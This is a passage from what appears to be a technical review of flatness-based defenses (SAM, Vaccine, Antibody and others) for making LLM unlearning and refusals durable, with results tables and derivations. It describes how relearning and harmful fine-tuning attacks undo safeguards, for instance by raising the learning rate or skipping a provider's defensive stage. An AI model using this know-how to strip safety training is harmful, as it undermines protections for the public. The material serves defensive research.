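Every variant beat plain NPO under every attack, and SAM was always best or tied for best. The ranking of the others depended on the attack. Weight averaging was almost as good as SAM against attacks using 20 samples, but it was the weakest of the five variants against attacks using 60.

SAM's lead over plain NPO shrank from 13 points with 20 samples to 8 with 60. Rough interpolation between the budgets suggests that plain NPO reaches 55% after about 33 samples and NPO with SAM after 60. That is a delay of about 27 samples, or at most 27 training steps if the attacker uses one sample per step. Repeating the same 20 samples three times was much less effective against the SAM model than using 60 different ones, but the two worked equally well against plain NPO.

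SAM helped other unlearning methods by varying amounts. With 20 relearning samples, GradDiff, which raises the model's prediction error on the forgotten text, returned to 55% accuracy without SAM and 35% with it. For RMU, the figures were 61% and 58%. The SAM version of NPO also held up better when the attacker fine-tuned on 60 samples of unrelated text, such as news, mathematics problems or film reviews.

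MUSE is a benchmark for removing copyrighted text from a model. It scores how much of the text the model can repeat word for word and how well it answers questions about the content. Fan and colleagues used a Llama 2 model trained on BBC news articles and another seven-billion-parameter model trained on the Harry Potter books. The table shows both MUSE scores after relearning.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of content |
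|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 |
| News, NPO after relearning | 56.6 | 57.6 |
| News, NPO with SAM after relearning | 51.5 | 54.7 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.6 | 58.3 |
| Books, NPO after relearning | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| Books, NPO with SAM after relearning | 58.4 | 38.3 |

Before the attack, verbatim recall was zero in all four unlearned models. On the news task, relearning restored 97% of the original recall with plain NPO and 88% with SAM. SAM helped more on the books, where it lowered verbatim recall after the attack by about nine points. The size of these attacks is uncertain because the paper's text gives 75 to 125 relearning samples, while a figure caption gives 200 to 600.

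The results also depend on SAM's radius. On the books task, a radius of 0.001 left verbatim recall at 70.9 after relearning, slightly worse than without SAM. A radius of 0.1 gave the best result, 53.0, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 34.7 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues' figures show complete forgetting before the attack at this larger radius, although they describe it as preventing the model from forgetting. They chose the radius by a grid search, and if they picked the value that did best under relearning, the reported gain from SAM is somewhat too high.

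### The evidence that the loss became flatter

Fan and colleagues show flatness only in the random-direction loss plots described earlier, which look much smoother for the smoothed models than for plain NPO. On the retain data, the loss surfaces of all the unlearned models look alike. From this they infer that robustness comes from the smoothness of the forget loss. They report no sharpness values and no correlation between flatness and resistance, so the study shows flatness and resistance but doesn't test whether the flatter of two models stays resistant longer.

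The closest they come to such a test is a comparison of three models: plain RMU, which changes only layers 5 to 7; RMU with SAM shifts in those layers; and RMU with SAM shifts in layers 1 to 7. At each step, the surface looked smoother and relearning recovered less. This fits the intervention claim, but there were only three models, and smoothness was judged by eye.

Measuring sharpness would have taken almost no extra computation, because SAM already evaluates the model at the shifted weights in step 3. The loss there minus the ordinary forget loss is the one-step worst-case sharpness at the training radius.

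Even so, the forget loss might have been the wrong one to measure, because NPO flattens it without help. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives a passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO's loss on the passage is

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + r^\beta\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the passage's log-probability times $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1. Suppose unlearning lowers the log-probability of a long passage by 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used on MUSE, the factor falls to about 0.0001. Plain NPO then has an almost flat forget loss wherever unlearning has gone far enough, whatever the shape of the harmful loss that the attacker will descend. A comparison of forget-loss sharpness might find little difference between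 models that relearn at different speeds.

SAM also changed the models' outputs, which makes it harder to attribute their resistance to relearning to flatness. Fan and colleagues attacked the models with adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimized to bypass the unlearning without changing the weights. Plain NPO lost much of its protection, while the versions with SAM and randomized smoothing lost none. They traced this difference to the first few words of each answer, where the plain NPO model's predictions were still close to the original model's but the smoothed models' predictions had moved away. A model whose opening words have changed more could take longer to relearn even if its loss were no flatter. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models with the same outputs and different sharpness.

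### SAM-based erasure in other kinds of model

Other teams have reported similar gains from SAM outside text-only models. In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied it to multimodal models, which take both images and text, to erase hallucinations, meaning descriptions of objects that are not in the picture. Their method shifts the weights in the direction that most encourages hallucinated descriptions, then trains the model to suppress them from there. Two other losses preserve accurate description and general fluency.

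They compared it with EFUF, an earlier unlearning method that uses the same three kinds of training data without SAM. The attacks either fine-tuned the model on 140 hallucinated samples or trained adapters on about 10,000 samples of the original data. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the image.

| Model and method | Before attack | After 140 samples | After adapter training |
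|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no unlearning | 49.4 | – | – |
| LLaVA, EFUF | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA, SAM-based | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl, no unlearning | 69.6 | – | – |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl, SAM-based | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

On LLaVA, the SAM-based model barely changed after relearning, while EFUF lost almost all its gains. On mPLUG-Owl, the SAM-based model's rate rose by 8.5 points, about half of EFUF's 15.5. The SAM-based models also hallucinated less before any attack, so SAM changed their behaviour and possibly their flatness too.

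Fang and colleagues did not measure sharpness because, they state, the computation is prohibitive for a model with seven billion weights. They used the damage from relearning and adapter training as a stand-in. This makes the argument circular, because relearning damage cannot both define sharpness and be evidence that flatness prevents relearning damage. The computation is also feasible, since Granziol and Juarev needed about nine seconds for one Hessian-vector product on a model with 32 billion weights.

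In one test on image classifiers, the effect of training for flatness depended on the stage at which it was done. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) removed some images from classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. It then retrained each model for one pass on the removed images and measured the rebound, which is how much its accuracy on them rose. Using adaptive SAM, which scales each weight's shift by the size of that weight, during unlearning reduced the rebound in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.3 points. Using it in the original training, before unlearning, increased the rebound in 17 of 18 comparisons. One possible reason is that a classifier trained for flatness learns features that make the removed images easier to relearn. If so, a flatter model could be easier to attack, depending on what it was learning when training made it flat.

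SAM can also leave a model fragile in other ways. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied relearning to a model unlearned with NPO and SAM on the MUSE books task. The model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from about 32.8 to 8.7 within 50 steps. Relearning had been expected to improve the model, and the paper's speculative explanation is that unlearning had left it with little margin around its retained knowledge. The result is for one model on one dataset, and narrow training can damage many models. But it raises a problem for the earlier MUSE comparison, because if an attack damages the model's general knowledge, a low score on the forgotten text afterwards may reflect that damage instead of the defense. Fan and colleagues list one general-ability score per model and none for each attack, so their results can't rule this out.

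### The retest on Llama

Rosati and colleagues attacked models that the original teams had published, including one unlearned with NPO and another with NPO and SAM. They trained all the weights on 1,020 of the WMDP-bio questions and scored each model on 255 questions it had not seen. Each attack could run for up to 510 steps, or three passes over the training questions. The table gives the number of steps until accuracy passed 60%, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations. Where no standard deviation is given, all three runs passed 60% at the same check.

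| Learning rate | Llama, no unlearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 ± 5 | more than 510 | more than 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 66 ± 11 | 73 ± 11 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 46 ± 11 | 46 ± 5 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 40 | 43 ± 5 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 46 ± 25 | 63 ± 11 |

NPO itself slowed the attack. Both unlearned versions took at least twice as many steps as the undefended model at every learning rate, partly because they started from a lower score (28% against 48%). SAM added almost nothing, changing the count by 7, 0, 3 and 17 steps at the four higher learning rates. The largest difference has a standard error of about 16 steps, and the others are smaller than the ten steps between checks. An attacker who picked the fastest rate for each model would need 40 steps for plain NPO and 43 for NPO with SAM.

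The only sign that SAM helps is at the lowest learning rate, where neither model reached 60%. After 510 steps, plain NPO had climbed to 50.6% and NPO with SAM to 45.6%. The gap is about 13 of the 255 test questions, more than three times its standard error across the runs. SAM may therefore slow an attack that uses a very low learning rate, but an attacker can avoid this by raising the rate.

The choice of unlearning method made a bigger difference than SAM did. GradDiff without a flatness term took 90 steps at a learning rate of 0.000008 and 70 at 0.00001, compared with 46 and 43 for NPO with SAM, although GradDiff's spreads were wide (60 and 26 steps).

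The comparison of NPO with and without SAM is the clearest case of flatness training that did not improve durability. Both models started from nearly the same score, 28.2% for NPO and 27.5% for NPO with SAM, and the main known difference between them is the SAM term. An outside team attacked them identically at five learning rates. Most other comparisons of defenses change the unlearning method, the data and the starting score at the same time.

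Rosati and colleagues did not measure the sharpness of either model's loss, so the retest doesn't show that flatness is useless. SAM may have flattened the forget loss on Llama without affecting the attack, which would count against the intervention claim. Or it may have failed to flatten the loss, which would only show that this training recipe is unreliable. Either way, the result is discouraging for a developer deciding whether to use SAM.

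The retest also used a different model. Fan and colleagues ran their WMDP tests on Zephyr, so the Llama versions in the retest cannot be the models in their published tables. The settings chosen for Llama may be worse, and the two versions may differ in other settings, such as the weight on the retain loss. The base model is also uncertain, since the retest's main text lists Llama 3.1, while its appendix lists Llama 3 and a starting accuracy of 51%, not 48%.

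The attack on Zephyr also used up to 60 passages of forgotten text, while the attack on Llama used questions in the same format as the test. The Llama attack ran for 40 steps of six questions, or 240 examples, four times the largest number in the original WMDP experiment. A defense could slow an attack for the first few dozen examples and then fail, which would produce a gain in the Zephyr study and none in the Llama study.

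A rough comparison suggests that both studies are compatible with SAM delaying the attack by a small fixed amount, but the retest is hard to reconcile with a large proportional delay. In the WMDP interpolation, SAM raised the number of samples needed from 33 to 60. If the delay is always about 27 samples, it would be four or five of the retest's six-question steps, too few for the retest to detect. If SAM instead always increases the training needed by about 80%, the retest should have detected it. The retest raised the learning rate gradually over the first 51 steps, so later steps had more effect. Assuming an attack needs a fixed total of learning rate, an 80% increase would have moved NPO's counts of 40 and 46 steps to about 54 and 63. The SAM model took 43 and 46.

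### What the defended weights look like

Rosati and colleagues also examined why some defended models resist attack at low learning rates. In their theory, a sharper harmful loss should slow an attacker, and sharpness depends partly on the singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in particular directions. If the defenses worked by making the loss sharper, defended models should have unusually large singular values.

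They found no such change. In all the defended models they compared, including those trained with NPO with and without SAM, each layer's singular values closely matched those of the original Llama model, and none exceeded about 15. They attribute the match to the ordinary optimizers and retain losses developers use to build these defenses, which discourage extreme weights.

Matching singular values don't imply matching sharpness, though, because the Hessian also depends on the data and on how successive layers line up. Suppose a signal from an earlier weight passes through a matrix on its way to the output, and the matrix stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1. With a squared-error loss, the curvature for that weight is proportional to the square of the stretch, so it is 10,000 times smaller if the signal runs along the weak direction than along the strong one. The singular values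 of the weights therefore can't show whether SAM flattened the loss.

Rosati and colleagues propose that existing defenses rely on this kind of alignment. They think unlearning arranges the layers so that the harmful loss is flat in the directions the attacker needs, while sharpness in other directions keeps the attacker from raising the learning rate. As evidence, they report that in runs that resisted the attack, NPO, GradDiff and a method called RepNoise reached a stage where the gradients were small and the loss stopped falling. Larger batches did not weaken most of the defenses, which suggests that noisy gradients were not the cause. Most of the models also lost their resistance when the team rescaled some layers without changing the outputs.

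Other results fit this reading less well. Optimizers that estimate curvature should make quick progress in flat directions. At the lowest learning rate, one of them, AdaHessian, broke RMU in about 183 steps and RepNoise in about 65, where AdamW had failed to break either within 510. But AdaHessian took 467 steps to break NPO (standard deviation 420) and 553 to break GradDiff (standard deviation 366). At a learning rate of 0.000005, it needed about 120 steps to break NPO, and AdamW needed 66. Curvature-aware training should have helped most with NPO and GradDiff, since they are two of the three methods whose runs reached the flat stage. The team did not report testing curvature-aware training on NPO with SAM.

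Sharpness measured before an attack can miss a flat stage that appears later. Rosati and colleagues found that defended models often had larger gradients than the original model at the start of the attack, and that small gradients appeared only after training had moved the weights. An auditor who found a steep harmful loss at the released weights would have no warning that the attack would later stall. Plain NPO reached the flat stage without any flatness training, so the stall does not require a developer to flatten the forget loss.

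## Refusal training for flatness

Developers have tried to make refusals more durable by flattening the refusal loss with respect to either the model's weights or its internal activations. Other defenses flatten the harmful loss instead. Most of this work addresses hosted fine-tuning, which the provider runs.

### Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, proposed one of the earliest defenses of this kind. They noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data changes a model's embeddings, the vectors that each attention layer passes on, even for the refusal examples it had trained on. The change grew with the share of harmful data. Their method therefore trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs those vectors:

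$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} \ell_s(\theta;\, e_1+\epsilon_1, \dots, e_L+\epsilon_L)$$

Here $\ell_s$ is the refusal loss, $e_l$ is the embedding after layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ contains the shifts for all layers. Vaccine finds the worst shift with the same one-step approximation that SAM uses for weights, so each update takes two gradient passes.

Flatness in the embeddings is related to, but not the same as, flatness in the weights. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ shifts the output by $\Delta W x$. For an input of length 10, an output shift of length 1 requires a weight change of at least 0.1. Training against embedding shifts therefore gives some protection against weight changes, but the radius $\rho$ alone doesn't determine how large those changes can be.

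Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on film-review classification, mixing harmful examples into 1,000 customer examples. With 5% harmful data, Vaccine reduced the share of harmful replies from 52.6% to 42.8%. With 20%, it reduced the share only from 60.0% to 56.6%. The Vaccine model already gave harmful replies to 43.8% of test questions before any customer fine-tuning.

They did not measure sharpness in the weights, but they did track the refusal loss during fine-tuning for several values of $\rho$.

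| $\rho$ | Refusal loss, first step | Refusal loss, last step | Harmful replies | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.0437 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.0041 | 0.0300 | 56.8% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0075 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 0.0059 | 0.0071 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

As $\rho$ increased from 0.01 to 1, the rise in refusal loss shrank about fourteenfold, but the share of harmful replies stayed at 54.4%. The loss was measured on the alignment examples, which had been used for 50 training passes, while the harmful replies were to new questions. Sharpness computed on the alignment examples could likewise fall without any drop in harmful replies.

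Later tests were less favorable. *Antibody* tested Vaccine on ten combinations of model and task, with 20% harmful data, and found that it did worse than ordinary alignment in seven. On film reviews, for example, 44.2% of replies from Llama 2 trained with Vaccine were harmful, against 36.3% from the ordinarily aligned model. However, *Antibody* proposes a rival defense, and Vaccine might do better with other settings.

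### Flattening the refusal loss in the weights

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) apply SAM directly to the weights. Their safety loss is a preference loss, which is low when the model favors a safe answer over an unsafe one. They train a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe answers using the model's last-layer activations. They then pick the 1% of neurons whose weights align most closely with the classifier's direction and apply SAM only to those. In their measurements, fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss.

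From this, Yang and colleagues derive a radius within which the model should stay safe. It is the radius from the distance argument, but with curvature measured only over the chosen weights, so it does not cover attacks that change other weights. They tested the method on familiar prompts, on prompts from other domains, and after training on mislabelled preferences. None of these tests is a fine-tuning attack, so it is unknown whether the method increases steps-to-break.

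*LoX* (2025) pushes the weights further in the direction safety training had already moved them, with no extra training. It then plots the attack success rate along that direction and along the average direction of later fine-tuning. Before the push, the model sits in a narrow safe valley, and harmless fine-tuning can move it out. Afterwards, it sits in a wide, flat region and stays safe after the same fine-tuning. The researchers had to fine-tune the models to find the fine-tuning direction. The plots cover only harmless data and show refusal behaviour, not the refusal loss.

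### Antibody's objective and algorithm

Antibody flattens the harmful loss $h$. It defines sharpness as the largest *fall* in that loss within a radius $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$S(\theta) = h(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} h(\phi)$$

SAM perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, but Antibody perturbs them in the direction that lowers it, because an attacker would move them that way. Antibody is designed to find the weights with the lowest refusal loss among those that minimize $S$.

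To first order, $S$ is $\rho$ times the length of the harmful gradient, so "flat" here means a shallow slope. Upward curvature makes $S$ smaller. Within a radius of 0.1, a loss with slope 1 and no curvature can fall by 0.1, but a loss with the same slope and a curvature of 10 along it can fall by only 0.05. The second loss is flatter by Antibody's measure but sharper by the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

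One alignment update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the refusal loss on harmful requests paired with refusals.
2. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss on the same requests paired with compliant answers.
3. Shift the weights 0.1 down the harmful gradient, and compute the harmful gradient again there.
4. Subtract the second harmful gradient from the first, which gives an estimate of $\nabla S$.
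5. At the shifted weights, compute the gradient of the loss on short generic refusals.
6. Return to the original weights and update them with a weighted sum of the gradients from steps 1, 4 and 5.

The weight on $\nabla S$ changes during training:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \xi - \frac{\nabla S^\top \nabla \ell_s}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\right\}$$

with $\xi = 5$. If the refusal gradient is at right angles to $\nabla S$, the weight is 5. If refusal training is already flattening the harmful loss quickly enough, the weight is zero.

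With a constant weight, steps 1 to 4 of Antibody reduce to an earlier defense from *Booster* (2024), which aimed to slow the fall of the harmful loss during harmful fine-tuning and did not describe this as flatness. Step 5 is closer to flattening the *refusal* loss, because it trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

The method's second stage runs while the provider trains on a customer's data. For each example, it compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a generic refusal. Examples whose answers are unlikely relative to the refusal get little weight in the update.

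### What Antibody's tests found

The main test fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics problems, for 20 passes. A moderation model classified the replies to 699 harmful requests that were not in any training set. The table gives the percentage of replies it classified as harmful, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful share of data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster | Antibody |
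|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 10.7 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 19.1 | 19.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 23.9 | 23.6 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 27.9 | 29.3 | 13.5 | 1.3 |

Antibody's score barely changed as the share of harmful data rose. It was less effective on a general instruction dataset, where 24.2% of replies were harmful, compared with 39.5% under ordinary alignment.

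The last column combines flatness with the other parts of the method. An ablation at a 20% harmful share added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Plus flat harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Plus weighting of customer examples | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Plus refusals at shifted weights | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The flatness term cut harmful replies by 10.9 points, a little under half of the total reduction. The ablation has no version with weighting alone, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction would remain without flatness.

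The result for the flatness term is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Booster, the same update with a constant weight, scored 9.1% in this setting, better than 13.0%. In an appendix, however, the changing weight consistently improved Booster, for example from 15.9% to 9.0% on news classification.

As evidence of flatness, the study plots the gradient norm on individual examples just before customer fine-tuning. The norms on harmful examples were clearly smaller after Antibody's alignment than after ordinary alignment. The norm measures the slope of the loss, which Antibody was designed to reduce, and the Antibody-aligned model also gave fewer harmful replies. But the comparison has only two models, and the study reports no Hessian values.

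It also gives a theoretical argument that assumes small steps. Once the harmful gradients are negligible, each update follows the harmless examples, which hardly changes the loss on harmful requests because the two kinds of text have little in common. The argument leaves out second-order terms, which Springer and colleagues blame for the damage from harmless fine-tuning. The omission mattered little in this test, since a model with ordinary alignment gave only 2.1% harmful replies after clean fine-tuning.

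According to the conference slides for *Antibody*, its first stage aims to produce a model that needs more training steps to become harmful. The paper reports harm at the end of training, not the number of steps needed to cause it. The closest it comes is a test that gave Booster more customer data, with and without Antibody's refusal term. The number of steps can be calculated from each dataset size, because training made 20 passes over the data in batches of 16.

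| Customer examples | Approximate steps | Booster | Booster with refusal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 625 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| 1,500 | 1,875 | 31.8% | 28.9% |
| 2,000 | 2,500 | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| 2,500 | 3,125 | 44.5% | 48.5% |

Harm stayed low for the first 625 steps and then rose steeply. The refusal term helped at 1,250 steps but made results slightly worse from 2,500 onward. The data come from separate runs on datasets of different sizes, and the comparison has no undefended model, so it can't show how many steps of resistance flatness adds.

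### Why the two kinds of flatness differ

A flat refusal loss lets the weights move further before refusals fail, while a flat harmful loss shortens each step of plain gradient descent. Ordinary refusal training already flattens the refusal loss but leaves the harmful loss steep.

Suppose a model's first word either refuses, with probability $p$, or complies, with probability $1-p$. Let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two losses are then

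$$\ell_s = \log(1+e^{-z}), \qquad h = \log(1+e^{z}) = \ell_s + z$$

At $p = 0.99$, the refusal loss has a slope of −0.01 with respect to $z$, and the harmful loss has a slope of 0.99. Both have a curvature of 0.0099 because they differ only by $z$. If $z$ is a linear function of the weights, the two losses have identical Hessians, so an auditor could not tell from the Hessian eigenvalues which loss is easy to descend, even though one is 99 times as steep as the other.

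To see how each kind of flatness affects attack time, suppose a developer could set each one separately. An attack moves one weight along a harmful loss of constant slope with a learning rate of 0.01, and refusals fail when the refusal loss has risen by 0.5.

| Model | Refusal-loss curvature | Harmful-loss slope | Steps, plain gradient descent | Steps, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
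| Flat refusal loss | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Flat harmful loss | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Both flat | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

Under plain gradient descent, the model with a flat harmful loss resists harmful fine-tuning ten times as long as the undefended model, but an auditor who measured only the refusal loss would rate the two as equal. Under AdamW, whose step length hardly depends on the slope, both models last equally long.

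A survey by Huang and colleagues groups Vaccine with defenses that try to keep the harmful loss high after an attack, although Vaccine's training objective contains only the refusal loss.

### Fixed recipes and attackers who choose

Antibody's protection depends partly on harmless data in the same batch. For example, if the harmless examples contribute 0.8 to a weight's gradient and the harmful ones contribute −1.0, the total is −0.2, and AdamW's first step moves the weight by a full learning rate in the harmful direction. If flattening shrinks the harmful contribution to −0.1, the total becomes 0.7 and the weight moves the other way. When all the data is harmful, the total is −1.0 without flattening and −0.1 with it, and AdamW's first step is the same in both cases.

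A provider can keep this advantage because it sets the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the weighting of examples. Under Antibody's default recipe, even the ordinarily aligned model gave harmful replies only 23.9% of the time after about 1,250 steps. Rosati and colleagues' attacks, which trained only on harmful examples, took an undefended Llama chat model past 60% in 40 to 293 steps. The models and graders differ, but the provider's recipe is evidently a mild attack.

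Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the second stage, leaving only the alignment. With the flatness term alone, 13.0% of replies were still harmful even under the provider's recipe. Changing the recipe weakens the protection further. In the Antibody experiments, Booster's harm score rose significantly when the number of passes increased from 10 to 100, and it also climbed rapidly with the learning rate. The full Antibody method stayed below 10% through 100 passes but lost much of its protection at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default, which the Antibody paper lists as a limitation.

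These sweeps varied one setting at a time. Hossain and colleagues instead searched over the settings of one type of adapter attack, running 70 trials on a single Llama model, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) aligned Llama 2 7B with Vaccine, with Booster or with both, then fine-tuned each version on 500 purely harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, all three versions refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, the Vaccine version refused three, the Booster version five and the combined version two. A second run of the combined version refused four, so the differences between defenses could be due to chance, as Akram and colleagues acknowledge. Each version lost at least half its refusals after a single pass, but without an undefended model for comparison, the test doesn't show whether either method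 slowed the attack.

### Curvature and harm side by side

No published study yet appears to compare the Hessian eigenvalues or traces of several refusal-trained models with how harmful those models are after fine-tuning. The closest results use other measures.

| Study | Quantity measured | Result | Harm after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (Vaccine) | Rise in refusal loss during fine-tuning | Fell from 0.0397 to 0.0012 as $\rho$ rose from 0.01 to 10 | Fell from 54.4% to 44.2% |
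| *Antibody* | Gradient length on harmful examples | Shorter than after ordinary alignment | 13.0% with the flatness term, 23.9% without |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Largest Fisher eigenvalue in each part of the network | About 100 times lower after alignment | Up to 85.7%, from near 0% |

*When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closest to reporting curvature. For each block of weights, it computes the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. Safety training lowered this value about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning the aligned models on only 100 harmless examples still raised attack success to as much as 85.7%, so a flat refusal loss at release did not make them durable.

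Much of that flattening may come from the model refusing more confidently. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. In the one-word model above, the Fisher value for $z$ is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, so raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers it by a factor of 100. The comparison is also with the unaligned starting model, which had few refusals to lose, so it can't show which of two safe models would stay safe longer under harmful fine-tuning.

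Curvature also changed during fine-tuning. In the final layer, the largest eigenvalue for one set of weights rose 11.2-fold after the 100 harmless examples, while the matching value for science questions rose 1.2-fold. The study found that adaptive SAM and low-rank adapters limited this late sharpening and reduced the early loss of refusals, but both gave less protection as the fine-tuning data grew.

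## Reparametrization: the same model with a different sharpness

Hessian eigenvalues are hard to compare across defended models because two sets of weights can give the same output for every input and still have very different Hessians. Changing from one such set to another is called a reparametrization. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this fact to argue against the idea that flat minima explain why some networks do well on new data. Its example is networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the doubling. The network computes the same function, but its loss is now sharper in some weights and flatter in others. Larger factors can make a good minimum arbitrarily sharp, so sharpness alone cannot explain how well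 a network performs.

Language models allow similar changes. In several places, two sets of weights affect the output only through their product, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

### Rescaling two weights

Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output is their product. The safe output is 1, so the safety loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$$

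Wherever $ab = 1$, the loss is at its minimum and its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and $a^2+b^2$. The top eigenvalue is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, although the model outputs 1 at both points. Moving $b$ from 0.1 to 0.2 at the second point doubles the output and raises the loss to 0.5, while a move of the same length from the first point raises the loss by at most about 0.01. A developer could move the model from the second point to the first before an audit, cutting its measured sharpness fiftyfold without changing any of its outputs.

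Adaptive sharpness avoids this by measuring each weight's change as a fraction of that weight's size. Write the new weights as $a(1+u)$ and $b(1+v)$. Since $ab = 1$, the output is $(1+u)(1+v)$ at both points, and the loss no longer depends on which point the move started from. The Hessian with respect to $u$ and $v$ has a 1 in every entry, so its top eigenvalue is 2 at both. For a general model, the worst-case version is

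$$\max_{\|\delta/|\theta|\,\|\le\rho} \ell(\theta+\delta)-\ell(\theta)$$

where the division goes weight by weight. At a minimum this is about $\rho^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $DHD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' sizes. Power iteration can compute it with the same Hessian-vector products as before, multiplying by $D$ on either side.

VISAGE has a coarser form of this protection because it scales its random directions layer by layer. Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing another by ten therefore does not change the score. Chen et al. and Fan et al. added noise of equal size to every weight, which does not give this protection.

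The same problem arises outside safety work when researchers compare unrelated models. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) measures curvature along the weight changes that training makes, and this measure includes a factor that depends on the size of the weights. To compare model families, the paper uses only a ratio whose numerator and denominator come from the same starting weights, so the factor cancels.

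### What adaptive sharpness leaves out

Adaptive sharpness scales each weight separately, so it can still change under some reparametrizations. Suppose the output is $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$, and $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$ are both $(1, 0)$. The top adaptive eigenvalue is 2. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees, to about $(0.71, 0.71)$, keeps the output at 1 but lowers that eigenvalue to 1. Ordinary sharpness stays at 2.

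Adding a layer also changes the top adaptive eigenvalue. If the output is $abc$ and all three weights are 1, the eigenvalue is 3, even though multiplying by the third weight leaves the output unchanged. Comparing models with different numbers of layers would need some further correction.

### Equal adaptive sharpness, different attack times

Even a sharpness measure that was invariant to reparametrization would have a second problem, because gradient descent is not invariant. Suppose an attacker wants the two-weight model to output 2. The harmful loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-2)^2$, which starts at 0.5, and the model counts as broken once this loss falls to 0.125. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, four copies of the model give these results.

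| Weights $(a, b)$ | Output | Largest eigenvalue of safety loss | Adaptive value | Steps-to-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 275 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100 | 2 | 7 |
| (31.6, 0.0316) | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | 10,000 | 2 | Training diverges |

In the last row, the harmful loss rises to about 40 after one step and 3,300 after two.

The cause is a change in the update metric, the matrix that converts a gradient into a weight change. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix such that the weights $\theta$ and $A\theta$ always give the same outputs. The gradient at $A\theta$ is then $A^{-\top}$ times the gradient at $\theta$. Taking one step from $A\theta$ and converting the result back gives

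$$\theta_{t+1} = A^{-1}\big(A\theta_t - \eta\nabla\ell(A\theta_t)\big) = \theta_t - \eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t)$$

Training the rescaled copy therefore amounts to training the original with every gradient multiplied by $A^{-1}A^{-\top}$. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues state this result for plain gradient descent and note that other optimizers need their own analysis. For the rescaling from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$, $A$ has diagonal entries 10 and 0.1, and $A^{-1}A^{-\top}$ has diagonal entries 0.01 and 100, so steps in $a$ become 100 times smaller and steps in $b$ 100 times larger.

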